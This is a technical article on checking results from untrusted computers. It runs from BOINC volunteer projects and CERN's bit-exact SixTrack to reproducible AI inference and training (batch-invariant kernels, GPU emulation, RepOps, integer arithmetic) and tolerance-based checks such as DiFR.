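In volunteer computing, scientists send pieces of a large calculation to computers owned by members of the public. The scientists don't know the owners and can't inspect the machines, so they can't tell directly whether a computer worked properly or did the calculation at all. They also can't check every result against a trusted machine, because then they would have to do all the work themselves.

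Most projects use BOINC, software that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. Anderson (2019) counted about 700,000 participating devices. They had different operating systems, and their processors and GPUs came from several makers. SETI@home, which searches radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, had 86 versions of its two programs to run on these different devices.

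### Two copies of every job

BOINC's basic method is to give the same job to two volunteers and compare their results. Einstein@Home, which looks for pulsars in data from radio telescopes, sends each job to computers with different owners and typically gives them two weeks to finish. A program called the validator then compares the two results. If they agree, the project keeps one of them, and both volunteers receive credit, a score that projects display on leader boards. If they disagree, the server sends the job to a third computer, and continues sending out copies until enough results agree or the job reaches its limit on copies.

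According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), BOINC is designed to treat everything except the project's own servers as unreliable, "even maliciously so". *SETI@home* (2025) lists sources of unreliable results: overheated or overclocked hardware, bugs in particular versions of the program, and volunteers who tried to get credit for jobs they hadn't done.

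Granting credit only when results match removes most of the reward for making results up, but it doesn't work if the answer is easy to guess. In a search for large prime numbers, for example, a cheat who always answers "not prime" will nearly always match an honest volunteer. Anderson's remedy is to make the program also return intermediate values, which a volunteer can't know without doing the calculation.

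Running every job twice cuts a project's computing power by half, or slightly more because of the third copies. BOINC can reduce this loss through adaptive replication. The server counts how many of a computer's results in a row have been confirmed. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. On SETI@home, a trusted computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned a number of valid results.

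Anderson writes that this keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. But a volunteer could return correct results until the server trusts their computer, and then start cheating. If the server then checks one job in 100 at random, the volunteer can return 99 false results on average before the first check. The project will already have accepted those results, so it would have to rerun those jobs.

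### Accepting small differences

Honest volunteers can also return different numbers, because their processors and mathematical libraries round differently. The simplest solution is to set a tolerance, the largest difference the validator accepts. SETI@home uses one because rounding differences build up in its Fourier transforms, which split a radio signal into its frequencies.

Comparing results within a tolerance takes almost no extra computing time and works with any two computers. It suits numerically stable programs, in which small differences stay small, but most physical simulations are not stable. For a chaotic model, a tolerance wide enough to accept two honest volunteers' results would also accept almost any other result.

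For such programs, Anderson suggests checking a physical law instead, such as conservation of energy. This check can expose a broken computer without running the program twice. It is weaker against a cheat, who could return a simulation that obeys the law but started from different conditions.

### Sending copies only to similar machines

A second solution is to compare results only from computers that should return identical bits. *Homogeneous Redundancy* (Taufer, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) presented this method for molecular simulations. The server sorts computers into classes, sends the first copy of a job to any computer, and sends all further copies to computers in the same class. BOINC offers a coarse sorting by operating system and processor maker, and a finer one that also considers the processor model. A related option is to send all copies to the same version of the program,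 since the results from a GPU version and a processor version may both be correct but not comparable.

The developers don't have to change the program's arithmetic, but the server has less choice about where to send a job. If the first copy goes to a rare type of computer, the job may have to wait until another of that type is free. Dividing computers into narrower classes makes such waits more likely, but broader classes may include computers that round differently.

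Agreement is also weaker evidence of a correct result when the machines are alike, because they can share the same error. Two Pentium 4s, for example, would have returned the same value for the sine in the first section, although a GNU library computed a different one.

### How CERN made SixTrack identical everywhere

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, chose a third solution for its volunteer project LHC@home, making the program return the same bits on every computer. The program, SixTrack, typically follows 60 protons at a time around the Large Hadron Collider for up to a million turns to see whether they stay on a stable orbit. Their motion can be chaotic, so accepting results that agree within a tolerance would not work.

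McIntosh, Schmidt and de Dinechin (2006), in *Massive Tracking on Heterogeneous Platforms*, describe how the team found the differences. CERN had first run SixTrack on its staff's desktop computers. In an early study, about 1,000 of 60 million input numbers differed by one ULP between Windows 2000 and Windows XP, because the two systems converted them differently. A new compiler solved that problem, but in longer simulations, a few jobs in every thousand still gave different results on 32-bit and 64-bit processors.

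The team traced one of these differences to the turn where it began, then to the step, the statement and finally the single operation, an exponential. Another difference came from a logarithm. In a test of exp(x) on a million values of x between −0.5 and 0.5, results from a 32-bit Intel processor and a 64-bit AMD processor differed for only seven values, each time by one ULP. Herr, McIntosh and colleagues report in *Large Scale Beam-Beam Simulations for the CERN LHC Using Distributed Computing* (2006) that even the same compiled program, with its libraries built in, could give different results on different processors.

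In *Christian Søttrup, please check reply*, Søttrup (2004), one of LHC@home's developers, told volunteers that the project was running only some of its studies because of these rare differences. The compiler's makers had told the team that they guaranteed accuracy only to the 15th decimal.

The team considered running each study on only one type of processor, but instead replaced SixTrack's mathematical functions with those of crlibm, the library of correctly rounded functions from Lyon. On a Pentium 4, crlibm's exponential function took 18% longer than the standard one on average, and its slowest case took 7.5 times as long as the standard one's. The team also used the same compiler for Windows and Linux, switched off the processor's 80-bit format, avoided newer instructions, and built the libraries into the program file.

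The differences disappeared. The team then repeated a large study and ran every job at least twice. The only mismatches came from three failing processors, two in desktop computers and one in CERN's computing center. After more than a million jobs, McIntosh and colleagues were confident that any remaining difference came from a hardware fault or an overclocked processor, though they couldn't prove it.

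LHC@home ran each job at least three times and accepted a result only if two runs gave identical output. About 30,000 volunteers had registered up to 60,000 computers, and the project rejected less than 3% of their results. McIntosh and colleagues attribute the rejections to failing computers, network problems and other sources of data corruption.

Because the results are identical to the last bit, any two supported computers can be used to check each other without a tolerance. The method mainly takes developers' time, and McIntosh and colleagues say that testing took more effort than changing the program. At first, the method worked only on Pentium-compatible PCs and with one compiler. In *SixTrack* (Michael and McIntosh, 2017), an exchange on the project's forum, McIntosh wrote that the program now returned identical results across operating systems and with different compilers. He was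 replying to a volunteer who suspected that Windows and Linux results did not match, so volunteers evidently still ran into inconclusive comparisons, whatever the cause.

### 57,000 climate models on home computers

The volunteer project climateprediction.net changes uncertain settings of a climate model to study how they affect simulated warming. Its thousands of runs are spread across volunteers' computers, so differences between the computers could be mistaken for effects of the settings. Knight, Knight and colleagues (2007) checked this with 57,067 runs in *Association of parameter, software, and hardware variation with large-scale behavior*.

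The runs covered 12,487 combinations of 10 model parameters, with various starting states, processors and software. For 43,692 of the runs, the researchers had an estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide doubles. They used classification and regression trees to relate these estimates to the runs' properties.

A regression tree divides the runs by the yes-or-no question that best separates high sensitivities from low ones, such as whether a parameter is below a certain value or whether the computer has a certain type of processor. The program then divides each group by the best question for that group, and so on. If the processor matters little, questions about it will separate the runs poorly. Because each group gets its own questions, a tree can also show that one property matters only in combination with another.

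A few parameters accounted for about 80% of the variation in climate sensitivity. The most important was the entrainment coefficient, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into clouds. It was associated with 30% of the variation, although both high and low values could produce a high sensitivity. Hardware and software also had detectable effects, which interacted with the parameters' effects. But Knight and colleagues found the hardware and software effects small by comparison, and concluded that one could treat them like the effects of a different starting state.

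This is good evidence that climateprediction.net can combine results from different computers. But it covers only one model and one global quantity, and version 3.1 of EC-Earth did produce different climates on two machines. The finding also doesn't help a project check an individual volunteer's result. Two honest volunteers using the same settings will get different weather and may get somewhat different sensitivities, so a false value within that range would look normal.

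### When two matching copies are both false

Replication works only if two volunteers rarely return the same false result. The chance that they do depends on how many volunteers are dishonest and, much more, on whether the dishonest ones cooperate.

Suppose that 5% of volunteers always return false results, and the server sends two copies of each job to volunteers chosen at random. Both copies go to honest volunteers in 0.95² = 90.25% of cases and to dishonest ones in 0.05² = 0.25%. In the remaining 9.5%, one copy goes to an honest volunteer and the other to a dishonest one, and the results differ.

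If the dishonest volunteers all return the same false answer to the same job, their copies always match. The share of matching pairs that are false is then

0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.9025) = 0.28%, or about 1 in 360.

If cheats invent their answers separately, two false results match only by luck. If the chance of a match is 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 1 in 360,000. It would be far lower for long numerical outputs, but in the search for primes, cheats might all give the same obvious answer without colluding.

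When a job goes to a third computer, as 9.5% do, the third volunteer is dishonest in 5% of cases and, if the cheats cooperate, confirms the false result. That adds 0.475 percentage points to the original 0.25%, so the project accepts a false result for 0.725% of all jobs. For any dishonest share d, the figure is 3d² − 2d³.

| Dishonest volunteers | Matching pairs that are false, separate cheats | Matching pairs that are false, cooperating cheats | All jobs with a false result, cooperating cheats |
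|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5% | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 140 |
| 20% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 10 |

Requiring three matching results instead of two would lower the 0.725% to about 0.12%, but each job would take at least 50% more computing. Einstein@Home required three in its first year and then changed to two.

The same formula gives a limit for LHC@home, which also accepted any result that two of three copies agreed on. The project rejected nearly 3% of results. If cooperating cheats had returned all of these, about 3% of volunteers would have been cheats, and about 0.3% of the accepted results would have been false. The true share of false results was probably much lower, since broken computers rarely make the same mistake. But this reasoning assumes an honest majority. If 97% of volunteers had been cooperating cheats, the project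 would have rejected the honest results, which would also have been about 3% of the total.

Homogeneous redundancy can make collusion easier because it sends every copy of a job to the same class of computer. Suppose a group owns 1% of all computers, and all of them belong to a class that contains 5% of computers. If the group gets the first copy of a job, the chance that it also gets the second is 1% under random assignment, but 20% under homogeneous redundancy.

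### Who controls the jobs and the code

These calculations depend on the project's server assigning each job. Two accomplices who could choose their own jobs would take the same ones and return matching false results every time, even if other cheats were rare. The server also has to detect when two accounts belong to the same person, or one cheat could supply both results for a job. Volunteers accept the project's control because they joined to help it, but two states checking each other's computations would have no neutral party to assign the jobs.

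The project normally writes the program too, but BOINC lets volunteers compile their own version if the source code is public. SETI@home volunteers produced versions for various GPUs, many of which the project later adopted. If such a version contained a bug and many volunteers installed it, their computers could return the same wrong answer, and the validator would accept it, just as it would if they had cheated together. BOINC projects usually provide reference jobs with known results so that volunteers can test their versions, but these can reveal only bugs that affect those jobs.

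Wrongly rejecting a result does little harm in volunteer computing. An honest volunteer loses some credit, and the project repeats a job that took perhaps ten hours on a home computer. A project can therefore reject every mismatch without finding out whether it came from an overheated processor, a math library that computes logarithms differently, or cheating.

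## Repeating AI computations exactly on different hardware

A volunteer project can compare only results from similar computers, or it can make its program return the same bits on every computer, as CERN did. AI developers have tried both approaches and added two more. Most of their work concerns inference (running a finished model) rather than training, which produces the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its input.

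| Method | Where the bits match | Closest counterpart in scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Match the conditions | GPUs of the same type | BOINC's homogeneous redundancy |
| Emulate the chip | An NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary processor | Running an older processor's library code on a newer one |
| Impose one arithmetic on every chip | NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | SixTrack at CERN |
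| Use integers throughout | ARM and x86 processors, and one matrix product on an Apple GPU | Integer sums in ocean models |

### Why the batch changes the answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token that could come next. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, the same question should get the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the common explanation, atomic additions whose order varies from run to run, is mostly wrong. A typical pass through a language model contains no atomic additions, and a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times returns the same bits every time.

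The post identifies batch size as the cause instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the GPU. When the batch is large, there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial sums. For example, if one core of the three-digit computer from the first section adds 1.00, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.004 in this order, it gets 1.00. If two cores take two numbers each, they get 1.00 and 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

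Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The input was unfavorable because its positive and negative products nearly cancelled, but the effect also appears with ordinary questions. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output. In models that reason step by step, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

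### Kernels that ignore the batch

Batch invariance means that a model's output for one request doesn't depend on how many requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines achieved this by rewriting the kernels that contain sums so that they group the additions the same way for every batch size. For example, when the model rescales its values, one core always adds up a whole row, even if other cores are idle.

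Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder to repeat exactly because its sums get longer as the text grows. Standard software may cut a 1,000-token text into two parts or eight, depending on how many cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel can always cut it into parts of, say, 256 tokens, so the boundaries stay in the same place.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) notes that the code released with the post deterministically ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The developers of SGLang, a widely used inference server, then built a deterministic mode on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that the original kernels reduce throughput by about 20%.

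The Chinese company DeepSeek made batch invariance a design goal for its models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels. One gives each request to a single core, which works well while there are enough requests to fill the GPU. The other spreads a leftover request over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first, so the results match bit for bit. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, with its own library. The company calls the attention overhead "negligible" but gives no figures.

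Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results differ because the server switches kernels when the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the relevant choices before the server starts. It took 4 to 17% more time per token than the standard settings of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server. The servers' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. These figures can't be compared directly with the 20% slowdown for Thinking Machines' kernels, because they come from different models and machines, and one measures throughput while the other measures waiting time. Detent's speed also depends on tuning for the expected traffic. With settings meant for another kind of traffic, it could take 4.17 times as long.

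Another solution is to pad every batch to a fixed size and leave the kernels unchanged. *CoRun* (2026) observes that many fast kernels return the same bits for a request regardless of its position in the batch or what the other requests are, as long as the batch size stays the same. These kernels don't need rewriting if the server fills empty places with dummy requests, although the GPU wastes some computation on the dummies.

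Developers also have reasons to want batch invariance. In reinforcement learning, a model practices by answering questions, and the training software then recomputes the probability of each token in its answers. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard settings, only 1.0 to 47.7% of the recomputed probabilities matched the originals bit for bit. In one of their tests, the mismatch made training collapse, while a run with Detent stayed stable. Still, *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) reports released kernels of several kinds whose results depend on the batch.

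Batch invariance resembles ECMWF's rule that a forecast must not depend on the number of processors. Neither guarantees the same bits on a different chip. *BlockLock* (2026), which describes another way to make inference reproducible, treats each type of GPU as a separate deployment and guarantees identical bits only within a single type.

### Recording the conditions

If the kernels are not batch-invariant, a verifier can recreate the original batch size instead. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tested this in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* with ordinary inference software and no deterministic settings. Repeated runs returned identical bits whenever the conditions were the same. Besides the input, and the random seed if the model picks tokens at random, the prover has to record:

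1. the type of GPU,
2. the exact weights, in the number format used,
3. how the model is divided among GPUs,
4. the versions of all software, including any custom kernels,
5. the batch size at each pass through the model.

Only the batch size changes constantly while a server runs, and recording it takes one integer per pass. The content of other users' requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests. But if a server reads new questions and writes answers in the same pass, the prover must also record the length of each request and whether the server is reading or answering it.

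Some changes were harmless. For example, adding a fifth request to a batch of four sometimes left the first request's results identical to the bit, and for inputs above about 4,000 tokens, batch size had no effect while the model read the input. Updating NVIDIA's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 had no effect on an A100 GPU, but changing from 11.8 to 12.1 shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5%. It is hard to know in advance which changes are safe, so it is sensible to record everything.

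Reproducing a result exactly requires specifying the GPU more precisely than by its generation. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. Cankaya attributes the remaining differences to the boundaries between chip generations. But the A40 and the A100 also gave different results, although NVIDIA sells both as part of its Ampere generation.

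Atomic additions are the main exception. Some kernels for models with compressed weights use them, and the order of the additions can't be recovered after the run. Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with one such kernel, but its results varied from run to run with another. Recording the settings can't solve this, so the prover has to avoid kernels that use atomic additions.

BOINC's homogeneous redundancy needs no record of batch sizes, because each volunteer's computer works on its own job. But the verifier still needs the same type of chip as the prover, and both chips can still make the same error.

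With batch-invariant kernels, the prover doesn't have to record the batch size, but the output no longer shows how many other requests the GPU was processing. Cankaya suggests that a prover might even be required to use kernels whose output depends on the batch size, so that a verifier can check the batch size.

### How matrix units add

A verifier who doesn't have the prover's type of GPU can imitate it in software. The main difficulty is the tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic and, unlike an ordinary processor, don't round after each addition. NVIDIA fixes the order of the additions within one instruction in the hardware. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) and *MMA-Sim* (Xie et al., 2025) work out the rules for rounding and ordering by testing the hardware.

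A tensor core on an A100 adds a running total and eight products of 16-bit numbers in one step. It finds the largest of the nine numbers, lines up the others with it, and cuts off everything beyond a fixed window of 26 bits. It then adds what remains as whole numbers and shortens the total to 32 bits. One instruction does this twice in a row to cover 16 products.

A decimal version with two products per step shows the effect. Suppose the window keeps two decimal places when the largest number is between 1 and 10, and more when it is smaller. The products are 0.006, 0.006, 1.00 and 1.00. If the small ones come first, the running total after the first step is 0.012. The core then cuts this to 0.01 and gets 0.01 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.01. If the large ones come first, the total after the first step is 2.00. The core then cuts both 0.006s to 0.00, so the total stays at 2.00.

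Swapping two numbers within a step doesn't change the result, because the core shortens them before it adds them. In this respect, each step works like a binned sum with a single bin. But the position of the bin depends on the running total, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Chips with a different window or a different number of products per step can return different bits, even if they receive the same numbers in the same order.

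### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and follows these rules, with a separate profile for each type of GPU. It also has to copy the GPU's approximations of functions, including their errors, so it can't use correctly rounded functions as CERN did. NVIDIA's chips compute exponentials and square roots in special units, whose results can be up to two ULPs from the correctly rounded ones. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the exponential unit and stored the outputs in a 4-gigabyte table.

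Above the level of the tensor cores, the emulator copies what the software does, such as where the compiler uses FMA and where it rounds intermediate results to 16 bits. NVIDIA keeps the cuBLAS code secret, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel the library uses for each matrix size. The emulator therefore looks up the kernel in a catalog, which Cankaya built by querying the library for each size.

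The test model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion weights in 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The emulator matched every bit of the feed-forward block's computation on four types of GPU (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). On an A100, it also matched all 71 million intermediate values of the more complex attention block, as well as a full pass through the model.

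These matches are strong evidence that the method works, since a single misunderstood rounding rule would probably have caused a mismatch somewhere among so many values. The comparison used kernels from CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library with public code. With the catalog, the emulator also matched cuBLAS, except on the H100 with very short inputs. For an input of 100 tokens on that GPU, cuBLAS used a secret kernel that the emulator didn't cover, and 37.9% of the values in one matrix multiplication differed.

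The emulator covers only NVIDIA GPUs, although researchers have measured AMD's matrix units in the same way. The emulator doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Most of the largest models use this design, and Cankaya expects it to need no new arithmetic. The emulator also doesn't cover training, where kernels more often use atomic additions. Developers can avoid these in training too, as DeepSeek does by giving each core its own buffer and adding up the buffers in a fixed order.

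Emulation is slow, so it is practical only for checking a sample. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Recomputing 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens would take three large server processors about a day, and following the GPU's order of additions would probably multiply this by at least ten. For 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, the paper gives 275 processors before the factor of ten, but omits its own assumption that processors reach only 60% of their top speed. With that assumption, the number is about 460, or 4,600 after the factor of ten. The paper's conclusion that "tens to hundreds of CPUs" are enough therefore holds only for the lighter workloads.

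Weather services have done something similar on a small scale by using a Cray setting that makes a newer processor run the library code written for an older one. This works without emulation because both processors follow IEEE 754, so the same instructions give the same bits, but tensor cores have no such common standard.

### One arithmetic for every chip

One chip would not need to imitate another if both followed the same rules from the start. Donaghy and colleagues built a library called RepOps that enforces such rules. It flushes subnormals to zero, adds the numbers in each sum in the same order on every machine, and forbids FMA. The general rule is to make every chip behave like the least capable one.

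Even an average can come out differently on different hardware. An ordinary processor divides each number in a list by 6 and rounds the result correctly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies each number by a rounded value of 1/6. On the three-digit computer, the first method gives 4.00 / 6 = 0.667 and the second gives 4.00 × 0.167 = 0.668. RepOps uses the second method on every machine so that the results match.

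With this library, Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took about a month on 48 H100 GPUs. After each step, the cluster computed a hash of all the data, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if a single bit of the data did. An outsider can replay a step on one NVIDIA GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor and compare the hashes.

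The single machine does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another, and to match the cluster's result exactly, it combines their results in the same order as the cluster. Within each node of eight GPUs, the cluster adds the GPUs' results from first to last. It then adds the six nodes' totals as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). The training text comes in a fixed sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

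Making results bit-for-bit identical slowed training considerably. The table compares the speed of RepOps with that of PyTorch, the standard framework, in tokens per second. The "gap" column compares 16-bit PyTorch with the 8-bit version of RepOps used to train Open-1B.

| Nodes | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
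| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

Donaghy and colleagues say training takes about five times as long as with PyTorch, which is the most favorable way to put it. The gap narrows with more nodes mainly because the cluster's slow network limited PyTorch's speed. The comparison is also between an 8-bit format and a 16-bit one. When both used 16 bits, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast on one node and 8.8 times as fast on six. None of these figures include hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, Open-1B trained at 169,400 tokens per second on six nodes, so PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast.

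The 8-bit format helps because the tensor cores multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers, and such sums are exact in any order. Part of the attention calculation uses 64-bit fixed-point numbers for the same reason, much like the integer sums in ocean models. But the format also made the model slightly worse. By the end of training, its prediction loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of a 16-bit model trained with the same recipe in PyTorch, so it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

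The fixed-order routine would also slow down on larger clusters. After each step, the nodes must add up their results and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. NVIDIA's standard routine sends the data in pieces, so its time hardly depends on the number of nodes. The fixed-order routine sends all the data in every round, and the number of rounds grows with the number of nodes. For 804 megabytes, it took 13% longer than NVIDIA's routine on two nodes, 59% longer on four and 3.5 times as long on six. Six nodes require extra rounds because six is not a power of two. On two and four nodes, a round took roughly 0.6 seconds. At that rate, 1,024 nodes would need ten rounds, or about six seconds, compared with less than one second for the standard routine if its time stayed the same.

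All of these figures come from the developer, and RepOps is proprietary. The team trained in seven segments, each restarted from a saved state. Some steps ran twice, and the team compared their hashes to validate each restart. This is a useful check of whether the cluster can reproduce its own results, but it doesn't test whether different chips produce the same results.

CERN got the same kind of guarantee with a much smaller slowdown. SixTrack ran on ordinary processors, which already gave the same results for addition and multiplication once the team had controlled the compiler. RepOps has to compensate for chips that were not designed to give identical results. A smaller slowdown is probably possible, however, since CertiSum slowed training far less, though only with 4-bit numbers and in a much shorter test.

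For inference, some developers change only the most important part, the linear layers, which consist of matrix multiplications. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a kernel for these layers that returned identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs for every matrix shape tested. An earlier method, LayerCast, computes with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Like He and Ding's extra digits for ocean models, the extra precision makes different answers less common but can't rule them out.

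### Integers from start to finish

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, avoids floating-point numbers altogether while the model runs. A program called tritify converts the weights once into integers that share a step size, and converts the values that pass between layers in the same way. Suppose the weights 0.26 and −0.51 have a step size of 0.01, and the inputs 1.2 and 0.7 have a step size of 0.1. The program computes

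26 × 12 − 51 × 7 = −45,

and multiplies the step sizes separately, so the result stands for −45 × 0.001 = −0.045. Any order of addition gives −45. The program does still round when it chooses a new step size between operations, but it follows one integer rule on every machine. It reads exponentials from a table prepared in advance, so no mathematical library can interfere.

Ocean models convert numbers to integers only for global sums and then return to floating-point numbers, so the results of all their other formulas can still vary with the compiler and libraries. tritify removes this source of variation, but it also changes the model. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, the integer version chose the same next token as the original in 509 of 512 positions. In the other three, the top candidates were nearly tied. A developer who wants others to check the service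 this way therefore has to run the integer version for users too.

The evidence that results match bit for bit is good for ordinary processors. Qwen2.5-0.5B produced the same hash on an Apple processor and an AMD server processor, with one thread or many. Karim also split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion weights, across three machines. Its seven-token answer to a question about the capital of France matched the answer from a single machine, and the hashes agreed at all 46 layers. But for GPUs, Karim shows a match for only one matrix product, on an Apple chip.

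Even with integer arithmetic, the output can depend on the other requests in the batch. tritify derives the step size from the largest value in a block of data, which may contain several requests. If another user's request contains a value ten times the previous largest, the step size in the example rises from 0.1 to 1, and the program rounds 0.7 to 1. The result is still exact for that batch, but it differs from the earlier one. Karim reports that detllm, a similar program by Barry, avoids this by choosing step sizes separately for each token or in advance. It returned the same hash on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors, but only for one small model.

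Karim claims no speed advantage. The GLM run took more than ten minutes, including setup, and the integer weights occupied 427 gigabytes, about twice as much as 16-bit weights would. The work is a preprint from a company that sells a related product. It doesn't include the public code repository, full hashes or exact commands, which are planned for a later release, so outsiders can't yet use it to repeat the main results.

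Matching hashes don't show that a model has been implemented correctly, as one of the tests illustrates. An early version of tritify set a constant in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, to 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. With this error, it agreed with the original model on only 45.5% of the decisions about which subnetworks to use. Karim had already run that version on six machines in three locations, including two Raspberry Pis, and the result had matched the single-machine hash.

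## Checking AI results within a tolerance

A verifier who lacks the means to repeat an AI computation exactly can still recompute it on another chip and accept small differences.

Three recent systems take this approach. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the text that a language model writes. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) checks the individual operations in a pass through a neural network. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which mainly checks fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a customer's data.

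| | DiFR | TAO | AFTUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier compares | Tokens, or compressed internal values | The output of each operation | Internal values and weights at the edges of a block |
| Where the threshold comes from | Honest runs on several setups | A rounding formula, and honest runs on four GPUs | The number format (no figure given) |
| Chips | A100, H200 | A100, H100, RTX 4090, RTX 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 and an Intel Xeon processor |
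| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | BERT-large, ResNet-152, Qwen3-8B, Stable Diffusion | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B, DINOv2-Giant, ViT-Large |
| False alarms | Below 1%, by choice of threshold | None on 1,000 inputs | Not measured |

### Feeding both machines the same text

A language model adds each token it chooses to the text, then uses the longer text to choose the next one. If "the" and "a" have almost the same score, a rounding difference can make the model choose "the" on one chip and "a" on another, and from then on the two runs continue different texts. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers.

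Comparing two finished answers is therefore of little use, like comparing two weather maps a month into a simulation. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, different honest setups agreed on 95 to 99% of tokens when given the same preceding text. If two chips agree on 98% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they will produce the same 500 tokens only about once in 24,000 attempts.

The verifier avoids this problem by feeding the prover's text to its own copy of the model. At each position, the model reads the prover's earlier tokens and computes which token should come next. If the two chips disagree about token 50, the verifier records one disagreement and still uses the prover's token 50 to check token 51. CESM's nine-step test stops before small differences grow too large, whereas this method returns to the prover's text after every token, so a different choice at one position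 never affects the rest of the comparison.

Checking the existing tokens is also faster than generating the text again, because the verifier knows all the tokens in advance and its GPU can process them together, often at three to five times the throughput. Cankaya likewise gave every setup identical tokens when comparing chips and batch sizes for *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*.

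### Scoring each token

Chatbots usually choose tokens at random, favoring more likely tokens. Most server software does this by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. A prover and a verifier who start from the same seed add the same random numbers, so any disagreement must come from differences in the model's scores.

Token-DiFR, the first of two methods in the paper, measures how far the prover's token falls short of the verifier's choice:

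δ = max(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c), where the maximum covers every possible token i.

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number, c is the prover's token, and T is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.31 for "the", 5.30 for "a" and 1.20 for "fish". Then δ is 0 if the prover reported "the" and 0.01 if it reported "a", a difference that rounding could easily explain. If the prover reported "fish", δ is 4.11, and something else is probably wrong. The verifier caps very large values of δ, then compares the average over many tokens with a threshold.

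Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by running the models honestly on A100 and H200 GPUs, singly and in groups of four. They then changed one setting at a time and measured how well the scores separated the changed runs from the honest ones. They report the results as areas under a curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. The table converts these into average detection rates at false alarm rates below 1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

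| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | Over 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored values for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 8% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives a more flattering figure for 4-bit weights, an area under the ROC curve above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That area includes performance at false alarm rates far too high for practical use.

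The method needs many tokens because most tokens are easy to predict, so one matching token gives almost no evidence of how the prover computed it. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens matched, and with 4-bit weights about 92% did.

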